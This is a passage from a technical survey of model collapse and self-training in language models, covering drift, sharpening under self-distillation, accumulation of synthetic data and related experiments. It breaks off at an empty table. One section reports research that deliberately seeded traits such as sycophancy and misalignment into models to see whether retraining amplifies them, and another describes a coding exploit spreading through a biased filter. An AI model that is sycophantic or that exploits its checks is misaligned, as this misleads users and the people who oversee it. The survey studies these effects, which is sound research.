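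If learners always choose the most probable language, the result depends on both the prior and the data. Suppose two languages have prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Speakers of the first say "x" 70% of the time and "y" otherwise, and speakers of the second do the reverse. Learners who sample end up speaking the first language 60% of the time. Learners who choose the most probable language after hearing two words end up speaking it 85% of the time, because they choose it whenever they hear one "x" and one "y". If they hear only one word, the prior never changes their choice, and they end up speaking the first language 50% of the time.

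*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies this framework to self-training, treating the model's built-in tendencies as the prior. It argues that passing 50,000 passages between generations slows the growth of these tendencies but doesn't stop it. The comparison is loose, since neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, as *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) notes. That paper adds that ignoring the difference risks model collapse. Ordinary training also looks for a single set of weights that fits the data well, which is more like choosing the best hypothesis than sampling one from the posterior.

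*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) describes Ren and colleagues as having proved in 2024 that repeated training is guaranteed to amplify biases in a model's prior. That guarantee cannot hold for a chain of learners that simply sample, because the chain settles at the prior. Growth beyond the prior requires something more, such as a rule that always picks the best hypothesis or a filter that favours some responses.

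### Seeded traits

Roe and colleagues tested whether a trait grows when models learn from their predecessors' outputs. They fine-tuned each starting model on a small set of examples to give it one of seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism about luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, misalignment, misanthropy, or pessimism about Nvidia's shares. They trained each later model on text from the one before. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted the trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the starting model's.

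In the first setting, models answered requests for everyday advice, and in each cycle the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. Traits mostly faded or stayed level. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the bliss trait stayed roughly constant, and in some runs it lasted for 20 cycles without growing. Belief in luck grew in a few runs with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle. Adding two seed examples made it fade almost to nothing by the sixth cycle.

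Even those few cases were hard to reproduce. When the researchers kept the seeded model and changed only the random numbers used afterwards, growth recurred in five of ten runs for sycophancy and none of ten for luck. It never recurred when they also retrained the seeded model.

In the second setting, base models wrote free-form documents to roughly imitate generated text entering pretraining data. Traits grew in 12 of 270 runs. The clearest examples, bliss and misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter model, came from runs with 30 documents per cycle, and the traits held steady or faded with 50. But several of these cases recurred under different batch sizes and learning rates.

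This is broadly what iterated learning with samplers predicts. The original model acts as the prior, and the trait lasts longer before drifting back toward it when the training sets are larger. "Idempotent" in the title means that repeating an operation has no further effect.

The third setting used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When each cycle continued from the previous model, belief in luck and bliss grew across a wide range of training settings, in some runs to an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, this growth mostly disappeared. The exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, but the trait still stopped growing after the second cycle.

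Unlike plain imitation, DPO rewards a model on every pair for being less like the original. These changes add up because each cycle continues from the previous model. DPO also penalizes a model for straying far from the version that began the cycle, so the reference point for the penalty moves with each new cycle. Roe and colleagues compare the setup to a company that keeps updating a model on feedback from users who have come to prefer its latest habits.

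Strong growth in the trait usually damaged the text. One model trained on lucky answers came to write almost nothing but emojis, and the misaligned documents became short and repetitive. With DPO, coherence scores stayed higher, but sentences became much shorter. As the trait grew, the model's range of likely next words widened at first, so a stronger trait did not mean a narrower distribution.

The experiments used small datasets, 12 test questions per trait and a single automated judge. They measured the average strength of a trait, which could stay constant while a model lost variety in other ways. They are good evidence that plain imitation does not reliably exaggerate a trait, but they provide little evidence about sharpening in general.

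### Showing the model a correct answer

Another version of self-distillation gives one copy of the model extra information. For each question, the model in training, called the student, generates several responses, and an exact check finds the correct ones. A second copy, the teacher, receives the question together with one of those correct responses. The student then learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on the student's own responses, which gives it feedback on every token.

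Nicolicioiu and colleagues show that the method also favours responses that resemble the one in the teacher's prompt. They treat the teacher as a fixed copy of the base model and add a KL penalty of weight β for leaving that model. Write y_c for the correct response that the teacher sees. The best distribution for the student is

p*(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp(E[i(y; y_c)] / (1 + β))

where

i(y; y_c) = ln(p₀(y | x, y_c) / p₀(y | x))

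and E averages over the correct responses the teacher might see. The quantity i is positive when seeing y_c makes y more likely and negative when it makes y less likely. Correctness does not appear in the formula. It matters only through the choice of y_c.

For two correct responses y₁ and y₂, the formula multiplies the base model's odds by

exp((E[i(y₁; y_c)] − E[i(y₂; y_c)]) / (1 + β))

If y₁ was already likelier than y₂, the distribution sharpens whenever the responses shown to the teacher support y₁ more than y₂ on average. They probably do, because the teacher sees common solutions more often than rare ones. In the five-response example, suppose the teacher sees A, B and C in the proportions 8 to 4 to 1, and that seeing a response doubles its probability and halves that of the other correct ones. With β = 0, the odds of A over B rise from 2 to about 3.1, and those of A over C from 8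 to about 17. Exact conditioning would have left both unchanged. If the student's new responses supply the next round's examples, A appears in the teacher's prompt even more often.

A stronger penalty weakens the effect without removing it. In a small simulation with two equally rewarded groups of actions, this form of self-distillation always ended up in the group that the base model slightly preferred, whatever the penalty. GRPO with any KL penalty kept both groups.

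The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs with several routes to a target, some short and some long. Self-distillation did well on a single attempt, with the best pass@1 of the compared methods on larger graphs, but extra attempts added little. On graphs where a missing link blocked the routes to one of the two targets, it failed completely, which suggests that it had learned to rely on the easy routes. Across 64 samples per graph, it also used the fewest kinds of route. Showing the teacher a variety of correct solutions from other models did not help, so a lack of variety in the examples cannot be the whole cause.

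On science questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials, the average results followed the same pattern.

| Model | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

These were multiple-choice questions, so a model whose answers vary will often get the right one within 16 attempts, and some of GRPO's advantage may be luck. The graph results are better evidence that self-distillation lost real alternatives, because a lucky guess rarely produces a valid path of 11 or more steps. Neither experiment tested teachers given other information, such as the error messages from a failed program. This feedback is about the student's own attempt and doesn't necessarily push the student toward a common solution.

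## Fitting to a finite sample

Repeated rounds with an exact check preserve the relative probabilities of correct responses only if the model generates unlimited samples. With a limited number, these probabilities drift, and correct responses can disappear one at a time even though the filter accepts all of them.

### Drift among correct responses

In the five-response example, an ideal exact check leaves A with a probability of 0.615, B with 0.308 and C with 0.077. Suppose each later round collects a sample of eight accepted responses, and the new model gives each response a probability equal to its share of that sample. C has a (12/13)⁸ = 53% chance of missing the first sample, and B has a 5% chance. If the sample contains five copies of A and three of B, the new model's probabilities are 0.625, 0.375 and 0, so C can't appear in any later round. The chance that C has disappeared by the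 end of the second round is 66%.

We can measure the model's remaining diversity by the chance that two responses drawn from it differ, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares. It starts at 0.52. Two responses drawn from the next model have a 1/8 chance of copying the same training example, in which case they match. Otherwise they copy two separate examples, which were drawn independently from the previous model, so on average they differ as often as two responses from that model would. Expected diversity therefore shrinks by a factor of 7/8 in each round, or 1 − 1/M with M accepted samples.

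| Accepted samples per round | Chance that C misses the first sample | Expected diversity after 10 rounds | Rounds until expected diversity halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53% | 0.14 | 5 |
| 32 | 8% | 0.38 | 22 |
| 128 | 0.004% | 0.48 | 88 |

If the rounds continue, one response eventually has all the probability. Each response's share is then either 0 or 1, but its average over many runs still equals its starting share, because drift is not biased toward any response. A therefore ends up with all the probability in about 62% of runs, B in 31% and C in 8%. The mode, A, disappears in the other 38% of runs, which could never happen if each round squared the probabilities instead.

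### Why the tails vanish

The best-known account of this process is by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early model collapse, in which a model loses the rare parts of the original distribution, from late collapse, in which it settles on a distribution that hardly resembles the original and often has far less variety. Three kinds of error can build up over the rounds:

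1. Statistical error comes from the limited number of samples.
2. Expressivity error arises when the model cannot represent the distribution, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks.
3. Approximation error comes from the training procedure, for example from a bias in gradient descent or in the choice of loss.

Shumailov and colleagues consider statistical error the main cause, and it is the only cause in the example with A, B and C. Their proof for such cases treats the loop as a Markov chain, in which the next model depends only on the current one. If all the samples in a round happen to be the same response, every later model will produce only that response. Any other model has some chance of producing such a round, so with unlimited rounds the loop ends up repeating one response with probability 1.

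A similar result holds for a model that fits a normal distribution each round to a fixed number of samples from the previous round's model, using unbiased estimates of the mean and variance. With probability 1, the variance shrinks to zero, but the expected squared distance between the fitted and original distributions grows without limit.

These two statements may seem to conflict. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, explain how both can be true, using a simpler case in which the mean is known and only the variance is estimated. If the true variance is σ² and each round uses n samples, the expected squared error of the estimate after T rounds is

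((1 + 2/n)^T − 1) · σ⁴

which grows exponentially. They simulated the process 10,000 times with n = 100 and a starting variance of 1. The variance was at most 0.05 in about 10% of runs after 100 rounds and in more than 70% after 500. But in the most extreme run it exceeded 10,000. A few runs like that keep the average variance near 1 and make the average error enormous, while the typical variance is only about e^(−T/n), or 0.007 after 500 rounds. Xu and colleagues argue that the typical run matters more, since developers train one sequence of language models and not thousands.

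### How long collapse takes

A proof that collapse is certain given unlimited rounds has little practical meaning without a time scale. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated one for models that simply record how often each word occurs. If a word appears λ times in the original corpus, the chance that it survives k rounds is at least

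1 − e^(−λ·g_k)

where g₁ = 1 and each later value is 1 − e^(−g) of the one before. The value of g_k always lies between 1/k and 3/k, so a word lasts for a number of rounds roughly proportional to its original count. For rare words in a large corpus the bound is nearly exact. A word that appears once has about a 2% chance of surviving 100 rounds, compared with 18% for a word that appears ten times and 86% for one that appears 100 times.

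Suresh and colleagues checked this on Wikipedia text with n-gram models, which use counts to predict each word from the few words before it. They generated a million tokens in each round. The proof covers only the frequencies of single words, but the bounds also matched the results for the models that used longer contexts.

For the normal distribution, they prove that the chance of the standard deviation remaining above ε after k rounds is at most

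(σ₀/ε) · e^(−k/(4n − 1))

where σ₀ is the starting value. With 100 samples per round, this guarantees a 95% chance of a tenfold fall only after about 2,100 rounds. The typical run gets there in about 460, so the bound is quite loose. Both figures grow in proportion to the sample size, and Suresh and colleagues conclude that collapse through sampling error alone could be very slow when models train on large datasets.

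Using larger samples in later rounds can keep drift from growing without limit. When a loop estimates the mean of a normal distribution with a variance of 1, a round with n_t samples adds 1/n_t to the expected squared error. Xu and colleagues show that the total stays finite if the sample size grows slightly faster than in proportion to the round number t. The same reasoning applies to A, B and C. If round t used 8t² accepted samples, expected diversity would level off at 0.42 instead of falling to zero, but the hundredth round would need 80,000 accepted samples for this one prompt.

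Bias makes the requirement stricter. Xu and colleagues consider an estimator that errs in the same direction every round, by an amount proportional to 1/√n_t. These errors add up instead of partly cancelling as unbiased errors do, so the sample size must grow faster than t². If it grows as t², the total error is proportional to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit. Sampling at a low temperature is worse still, because its bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so no schedule of larger samples would offset it.

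### Experiments with language models

Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on the test articles from 115 to 34. Perplexity is e raised to the average log-loss per token, so lower is better. To make the next training set, they divided the original articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process for several generations, in five separate runs.

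Shumailov and colleagues found that later models trained without any of the original data still learned something of the task, but lost performance, reported as 20 to 28 perplexity points. The models' text also degenerated noticeably. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits. Penalizing repetition did not help, and perplexity doubled. Keeping a random 10% of the original data in each generation left only minor damage.

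This experiment is weak evidence about drift, because the models generated their continuations with beam search instead of random sampling. The search kept the five most likely partial continuations at each step and returned a highly likely one at the end. Beam search sharpens the distribution, and it gives the same output whenever the same model gets the same input. It probably explains one of the main findings, that later generations produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability. They also produced some text that the original model would almost never have generated. Sharpening alone wouldn't cause that, so approximation errors must have accumulated too.

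Unlike a table of counts, a neural network can also give some probability to responses that are missing from its training set. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compared small sequence-generating networks with the exact predictions of genetic drift. The networks collapsed more slowly than drift predicts because they gave some probability to sequences outside their training data. However, this smoothing also preserved sequences that were not in the original distribution. The paper models retraining as drift plus a bias that one can measure for each type of network.

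*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (Liu, 2026) examined which features of language disappear. Liu followed five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters for eleven generations, including the original model. In each round, the latest version of the model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and trained on them for one pass. Liu tracked 17 features and assigned each a depth from 0 to 3, based on how many nested grammatical relations it requires. Words such as "however" have a depth of 0, passives and questions 2, and the subjunctive 3.

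| Feature in GPT-2's text | Depth | Change after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Connectives such as "however" | 0 | +126% |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | 0 | +44% |
| Dashes | 0 | +29% |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | −99% |
| Passives | 2 | −56% |
| Parentheses | 2 | −57% |
| Question marks | 2 | −92% |
| Subjunctives | 3 | −53% |

The model's perplexity on its own text fell from 41.2 to 13.1, so its writing became much more predictable. But standard measures of complexity rose. Words became longer and sentence diagrams became 45% deeper, which Liu attributes to long chains of loosely joined phrases. Judged by these measures alone, the writing would have seemed to be getting richer.

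Drift cannot account for most of these changes. GPT-2 originally used about 5.6 passives per 1,000 tokens, or roughly 4,000 in each training set. With that many examples, ten rounds of drift would typically change their frequency by about 5%, but it changed by 56%. Drift also has no preferred direction, whereas Liu found that deeper features tended to decline faster across all five models. Depth had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the speed of decline, compared with 0.23 for rarity, so something must have systematically favoured the shallow features.

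Liu argues that a deep structure requires several correct choices in a row, each of which can fail, while random sampling boosts surface markers. The sampling settings probably matter too. The main runs used a temperature of 0.9, excluded unlikely tokens and penalised repetition. When Liu removed these settings for five generations, the features of depth 2 still fell by 26.5%, but those of depth 0 also fell, by about 11%. The larger fall at depth 2 supports a penalty on depth. The fall at depth 0 is some evidence against the idea that random sampling boosts surface markers, although exclamation marks may have pulled down that average.

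The evidence for declining deep syntax is also strongest in GPT-2, the smallest model. In the largest model, features of depth 0 grew by an average of 345% while those of depth 2 fell by only 3%, so the deeper features declined mainly relative to the shallow ones. In another model, parentheses increased by 723%. All the prompts were openings of plain statements, which may have steered the text toward essays and away from questions. But Liu also trained GPT-2 on fresh human text for the same number of rounds, and depth then had almost no relation to how the features changed. The pattern therefore comes from training on generated text, even if the sampling settings and prompts exaggerate it.

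### Forecasting the loss of rare outputs

Running many rounds to find out what will disappear takes a lot of compute. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) develops a way to forecast it from single rounds. The method splits each round into two steps, drawing a training set and training on it. The exact probability of drawing each possible number of rare examples is calculated from the current model. Separate one-round experiments then measure how often a model trained on each number of rare examples produces rare outputs. Chaining the two steps predicts what will happen after several rounds.

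They tested this on ten kinds of generative model that learned a simple two-dimensional distribution. Each round used 128 training examples, some real and some generated, and the forecasts covered six rounds. A run counted as a failure if the most typical rare examples, which they call the core, fell below half their proper share of the model's output. For nine of the ten kinds of model, the predicted failure rates were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, a diffusion model with a deterministic sampler, the average error was 16.4 points, because its behaviour kept changing from round to round in a way that single-round experiments could not reveal.

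The method also worked on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with T-shirts as the common class and bags making up 20%. In one setting, 72 of the 128 training pictures in each round were real, and the experimenters added noise to the generated ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. The noise turned some T-shirts into pictures the classifier labelled as bags, and made the actual bags less typical. Counting the members of a rare category can therefore miss the loss of its most typical members.

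Even without the added noise, the image model lost typical bags faster than drift predicts. With eight real pictures per round, 42% of runs failed, whereas a model that exactly copied the shares in its training data would have failed in about 22%. The small sequence networks in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* collapsed more slowly than drift predicts. Drift is a useful baseline for a neural network, but whether the network collapses faster or more slowly than that baseline has to be measured.

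### When the filter relies on a small sample

A filter can also be inaccurate because it is based on too few examples. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) consider an organisation such as a hospital that keeps only the generated examples most similar to its own records. Those records are a small and unrepresentative sample of all patients, so the filter discards valid examples of conditions the hospital rarely sees.

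Keeping all earlier data, including the original, normally prevents the variance from collapsing, but Qiao and colleagues prove that it still collapses under this kind of selection. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution, and each round adds the quarter of new samples closest to a target at its centre. Those samples have about 3% of the current variance. After t rounds, the selected samples make up t/(t + 1) of the pool, and the next model learns from the whole pool. The variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, to about 10% of its original value after ten rounds. The earlier data slow the collapse, since training on only the selected samples would reduce the variance to 3% in a single round.

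In one set of experiments, a filter selected a quarter of the pictures an image generator produced in each round. When the filter's reference pictures were representative, selection reduced the damage from repeated training. When the reference set was skewed toward a few classes, two common selection methods did worse than random choice on CIFAR-10. After ten rounds, they scored 115 and 116 on a measure of distance from real pictures, where lower is better, compared with 106 for random choice. On pictures of faces, the same methods did better than random choice, perhaps because all faces have much in common. A filter that compares a language model's answers with a handful of reference solutions could have the same weakness, since it may reject correct answers that take an approach not found in those solutions.

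### Drift in filtered loops

In a filtered loop, drift is stronger when fewer samples are accepted, and a hard prompt may have very few. If only one is accepted, a model that fits its data perfectly will give that response all the probability, even if it could previously produce many other correct responses. The hardest prompts therefore lose variety fastest. Easy prompts can also lose variety if the training set limits the number of solutions per problem, as ReST-EM does with its cap of ten.

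Real models are less fragile than this suggests because they use the same parameters for every problem. Suppose 5,000 mathematics problems each supply ten accepted solutions, and 1% of all the solutions use a certain method. The training set then contains about 500 examples of the method. Even if none of the ten solutions to a particular problem uses it, the model can learn it from other problems and may later apply it to that one. By the formula for word counts, a method with 500 examples is almost certain to survive ten rounds of drift. A trick that works on only one problem can't be learned from the others. If it accounts for 10% of that problem's correct solutions, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten sampled solutions uses it.

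A method can still be less safe than its total number of samples suggests. If all 500 examples come from 50 similar problems, they are not independent, and a chance loss on a few of those problems matters more. Using new problems in each round would help, because the model would have less opportunity to memorise one solution to each. Restarting from the base model should help too, because the new model can keep whatever its training set doesn't contradict, including some probability for responses that the latest sample missed.

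Large samples protect variety only when the filter is fair. Suppose two correct responses start out equally likely, but the filter accepts one of them slightly more often, by a fraction s. According to a standard approximation in population genetics, the favoured response eventually displaces the other with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−M·s))

where M is again the number of accepted samples per round. With an advantage of 1%, this is 52% for eight samples, 73% for 100 and more than 99.9% for 1,000. In small samples, chance largely decides which response survives, and in large samples the filter's bias does. An exact check has no such bias, but low-temperature sampling has a similar effect.

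Reinforcement learning is more vulnerable to small samples than refitting to the frequencies of accepted samples, because policy gradients amplify chance advantages, as in Lochab and colleagues' experiment, and refitting does not. In simulations for *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), a group of correct responses that fell below an average of one sample per update rose back above that level within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of runs. *F-GRPO* (2026) shows that correct responses missing from a batch can lose probability even while the total probability of a correct response rises.

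## Adding earlier and human data

Developers can train each round only on the latest model's accepted outputs, add those outputs to the data from earlier rounds, or mix a fixed share of human text into every round. They also choose whether each round starts from the base model's weights or the previous round's. In an ideal loop with an exact check, the model stops changing after the first round, so these choices matter most when the effects of low temperature, a biased filter or small samples would otherwise compound.

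### Why a fixed share stops compounding

Suppose a share s of every training set is synthetic and the rest comes from a fixed reference distribution p_ref, such as human answers or samples from the base model. Let F stand for everything that generating and filtering do to the model's distribution. If the model fits its data perfectly, then

p_{t+1} = (1 − s) · p_ref + s · F(p_t)

F(p_t) is never negative, so a response's probability can't fall below (1 − s) times its reference probability, however many rounds follow. The KL divergence KL(p_ref ‖ p_t) therefore never exceeds ln(1/(1 − s)), which is 0.69 nats when half the data is synthetic.

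The table applies ten rounds to the five-response example. F squares the probabilities and rescales them, and the base model is the reference.

| Training data in each round | A (right) | B (right) | C (right) | D (wrong) | Right answer in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest outputs only | 1.00 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | 1.00 |
| Base-model samples and all outputs so far | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
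| 10% reference, 90% latest outputs | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| 50% reference, 50% latest outputs | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.026 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 80% reference, 20% latest outputs | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.041 | 0.24 | 0.68 |

With a fixed share, the distribution has settled by the tenth round. Accumulation makes sharpening much slower, but it continues past that point. Each new batch is a smaller part of the pool, so it shifts the distribution less, but the shifts still add up, and A would reach about 0.98 after 100 rounds.

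The floor applies to wrong responses too. If half the data comes unfiltered from the base model, even an exact check can't raise accuracy in this example above 82.5%. Correct human solutions would make a better reference.

Reference data is very effective against drift. When eight accepted samples are the only training data, the chance that two correct responses differ starts at 0.52 and falls toward zero. If those eight samples make up half the data and the other half is reference data, with correct responses in their original proportions, the chance levels off at about 0.50 on average. With 10% reference data, it levels off at 0.34. A real reference set is a finite sample, though, and can't prevent the loss of a response it doesn't contain.

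When the filter is biased, the share of earlier or human data needed depends on the strength of the bias. In the coding example, an exploit that starts at one response in 1,000 doubles its odds every round without that data. If a share s of the training data is synthetic, the exploit's probability grows by a factor of about 2s per round while it is rare, so keeping the synthetic share below one half keeps it rare. The exploit settles at 0.3% of responses with 40% synthetic data and at 60% of responses with 80% synthetic data.

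Ferbach and colleagues prove a general version for users who pick one of K outputs. This selection multiplies an output's probability by less than K, so if the synthetic share s is below 1/K, no output becomes more than (1 − s)/(1 − sK) times as likely as under the reference distribution. With four options and 20% synthetic data, the limit is four times. The average of e^r, where r is the users' reward, still ends up higher than under the reference, so the loop keeps some of the benefit of curation.

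Restarting from the base model gives no such guarantee. A model that fits its data perfectly learns the same distribution whatever weights it started from. Real fine-tuning is brief and leaves much of the starting model intact, so a restart works somewhat like adding an unknown amount of reference data. That probably explains why the seeded traits that grew under preference training mostly stopped growing when each cycle began from the original model.

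### Replacing or accumulating

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared discarding earlier training data (replacement) with keeping it (accumulation). They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new dataset as large as the original. They trained a newly initialised model either on that dataset alone or on that dataset and all the earlier data.

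Replacing the old data raised the loss on test stories round after round, and raised it faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. Adding new data to the old kept the loss level or lowered it at both temperatures. Later models in the accumulating runs also had more data and took more training steps, which could have hidden some harm. To check this, the researchers repeated the replacement runs with a dataset that grew at the same rate. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the old data must have helped. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment, which shows that reference data needn't be human to keep training stable.

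Their theory concerns linear regression with d inputs, T examples per round and random noise of variance σ² in each round's labels. Under replacement, the expected error after k rounds is

k · σ²d/(T − d − 1)

Under accumulation it is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) · σ²d/(T − d − 1)

When each round's data replaces the earlier data, the full noise of every round passes on to the next. When the data accumulates instead, round i contributes only 1/i of the pool, so its noise has a weight of 1/i² in the squared error. These weights never add up to more than π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds are run.

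A bounded error can still be much larger than the error from training on more real data. After ten rounds of accumulation, the error is 1.55 times its starting value, whereas ten equally large batches of real data would have cut it to a tenth. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that accumulation can produce a worse final model than training on the real data alone. The theory also assumes that the noise averages to zero, so it does not cover a filter or temperature that shifts the distribution in the same direction every round.

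Accumulation worked less well for an image generator that Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on faces. Its test error rose slowly even with all the old data in the pool. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear.

### How much synthetic data a loop can tolerate

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that records how often each token follows each context. Like other counting models, it is certain to collapse if each round trains only on the previous round's output. If every round also includes the original data, the expected distance from the first model stays below a bound that does not depend on the number of rounds. According to this bound, keeping the distance small requires exponentially less synthetic data than real data.

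That requirement is much stricter than necessary because it comes from a loose upper bound. If we measure the distance between two distributions by adding up the absolute differences between their probabilities, the distance is at most 2. By the same reasoning as for the floor, a model whose data has a synthetic share s is then at most 2s away from the first model. A synthetic share of 5% is therefore enough to stay within 0.1, with no exponential gap.

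Their simulations also tested which old data to keep. Training on outputs from several of the most recent models delayed collapse but did not prevent it. When each model instead trained on ten samples drawn at random from the real data and all previous models' outputs, only one of 100 runs had collapsed after 500 rounds. This suggests that a developer who can't train on all the data should sample from the whole history instead of using only recent outputs.

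Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied retraining in which each round starts from the previous round's weights. They proved that the model returns to the best available fit if it starts close enough to that fit and trains on enough real data. Their proof covered training data that was up to one third synthetic. In an experiment with face images, training only on generated images degraded the output, while training on an even mixture of real and generated images gave about the same quality as training on real images alone.

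Ferbach and colleagues extended the guarantee to larger shares. If λ is the ratio of synthetic to real data, their condition is

λ < α / (2Lε)

Here ε is the distance between the real distribution and the best one the model can represent. α measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values, and L measures how much that sharpness can vary between examples. If Lε is a tenth of α, the loop can safely use up to five synthetic examples for each real one, a synthetic share of 83%. If the model can represent the real distribution exactly, any synthetic share below 100% is safe, and each round multiplies a small error in the parameters by about s. These results assume unlimited samples and no filter. Bertrand and colleagues also show that with finite samples the model is likely to stay near the best fit.

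*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that train on each other's outputs. Collapse depends on whether unstable sources feed into a model, directly or through other models. A model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if that data comes from a model whose own sources are all stable.

### The dispute over practical relevance

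Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that fears of collapse rest on inconsistent definitions and unrealistic experiments. They examined 28 papers and found eight meanings of "model collapse", including any rise in test loss, an unlimited rise, vanishing variance and the loss of rare data. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The experimenters called this collapse because the error had risen, while others concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

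They object that many of the experiments assume synthetic text replaces earlier data. In practice, synthetic text is added to the human text that already exists, and developers have stored large collections from before synthetic text was common. They also calculate that, in a model that only counts outcomes, the time until a single outcome remains is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original distribution. With something like a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the loss of variety.

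This is a good argument about pretraining, but it doesn't apply to deliberate self-training. STaR and ReST-EM discard samples from earlier rounds, so replacing old data is normal in self-training, although both methods restart from a pretrained model and run for few rounds. The relevant sample size is also the handful of solutions kept per problem, rather than a quadrillion tokens. Seddik and colleagues similarly argue that a language model may have few training examples for any one context, so its distribution for that context could collapse quickly.

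In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert calls model collapse "an outdated worry". Lambert attributes it mostly to unfiltered, single-model loops and says that developers avoid it with human data, varied teacher models, deduplication and strong quality filters. The filters are the least reliable of these, because even a strong filter can have a bias that compounds over repeated rounds.

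The main theoretical case for concern comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They ask what happens as a training set grows while a fixed share s of it is synthetic. For linear regression with n examples and many more examples than inputs, the error on real data is approximately

σ²d/n + s²c²

where c² measures how far the synthetic labels are from the real ones. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error eventually stops falling. Giving the synthetic data less weight doesn't solve the problem, because the best weight approaches zero as the dataset grows.

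Dohmatob and colleagues warn that even 1% synthetic data can have this effect. They are right, but the remaining error is proportional to the square of the synthetic share. At 1% it is 0.0001·c², and with σ² and c² both equal to 1, it would not exceed the ordinary error until there were 10,000 examples per input. At 30% the remaining error is 900 times larger. In tests with GPT-2 models that wrote and learned from children's stories, a higher synthetic share slowed improvement. Dohmatob and colleagues expected the curves to flatten eventually, but this is a prediction rather than a test result.

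These results are compatible with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who asked whether error grows without limit over many rounds. Error can stay bounded and still never fall as low as it could have with real data.

Both sides accept that rare data is at risk. Schaeffer and colleagues predict that some of it will be lost, though they don't know how much or how quickly, and note that minority groups often bear more of the harm. Average test loss is a poor way to detect this. If a dialect makes up 0.1% of the test text and the loss on it rises by one nat per token, the average rises by only 0.001 nats.

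### Tests at larger scale

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text: web pages that a 7-billion-parameter model had rewritten, and "textbooks" that the same model wrote from scratch.

At larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with a fifth to a tenth of the training. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text. The best share of rewritten text was usually around 30%. Textbooks alone were clearly worse, though a mixture of one-third textbooks and two-thirds web text beat web text alone for a 1-billion-parameter model after about 20 billion tokens.

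This is strong evidence against the idea that any synthetic data must do harm, but it does not refute the regression theory, which assumes that the real training data matches the test distribution. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text and tested on more varied sources, so their human data didn't match the test distribution either. A rewritten page also keeps much of its human source's content, which may explain why the rewritten pages did better than the textbooks. Finally, they ran only one round and used a separate model to write the synthetic data, so no effects could compound.

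In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds without mixing in human documents. They used OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each round, the latest model generated a billion tokens and continued its pretraining on them. It wrote some texts without a prompt and others as continuations of the first 3 or 64 tokens of a passage from the original pretraining data. The scores are averages over six benchmarks, and perplexity is measured on the original data.

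| Model | Opening tokens supplied | Score before | Score after 3 rounds | Perplexity before | Perplexity after 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
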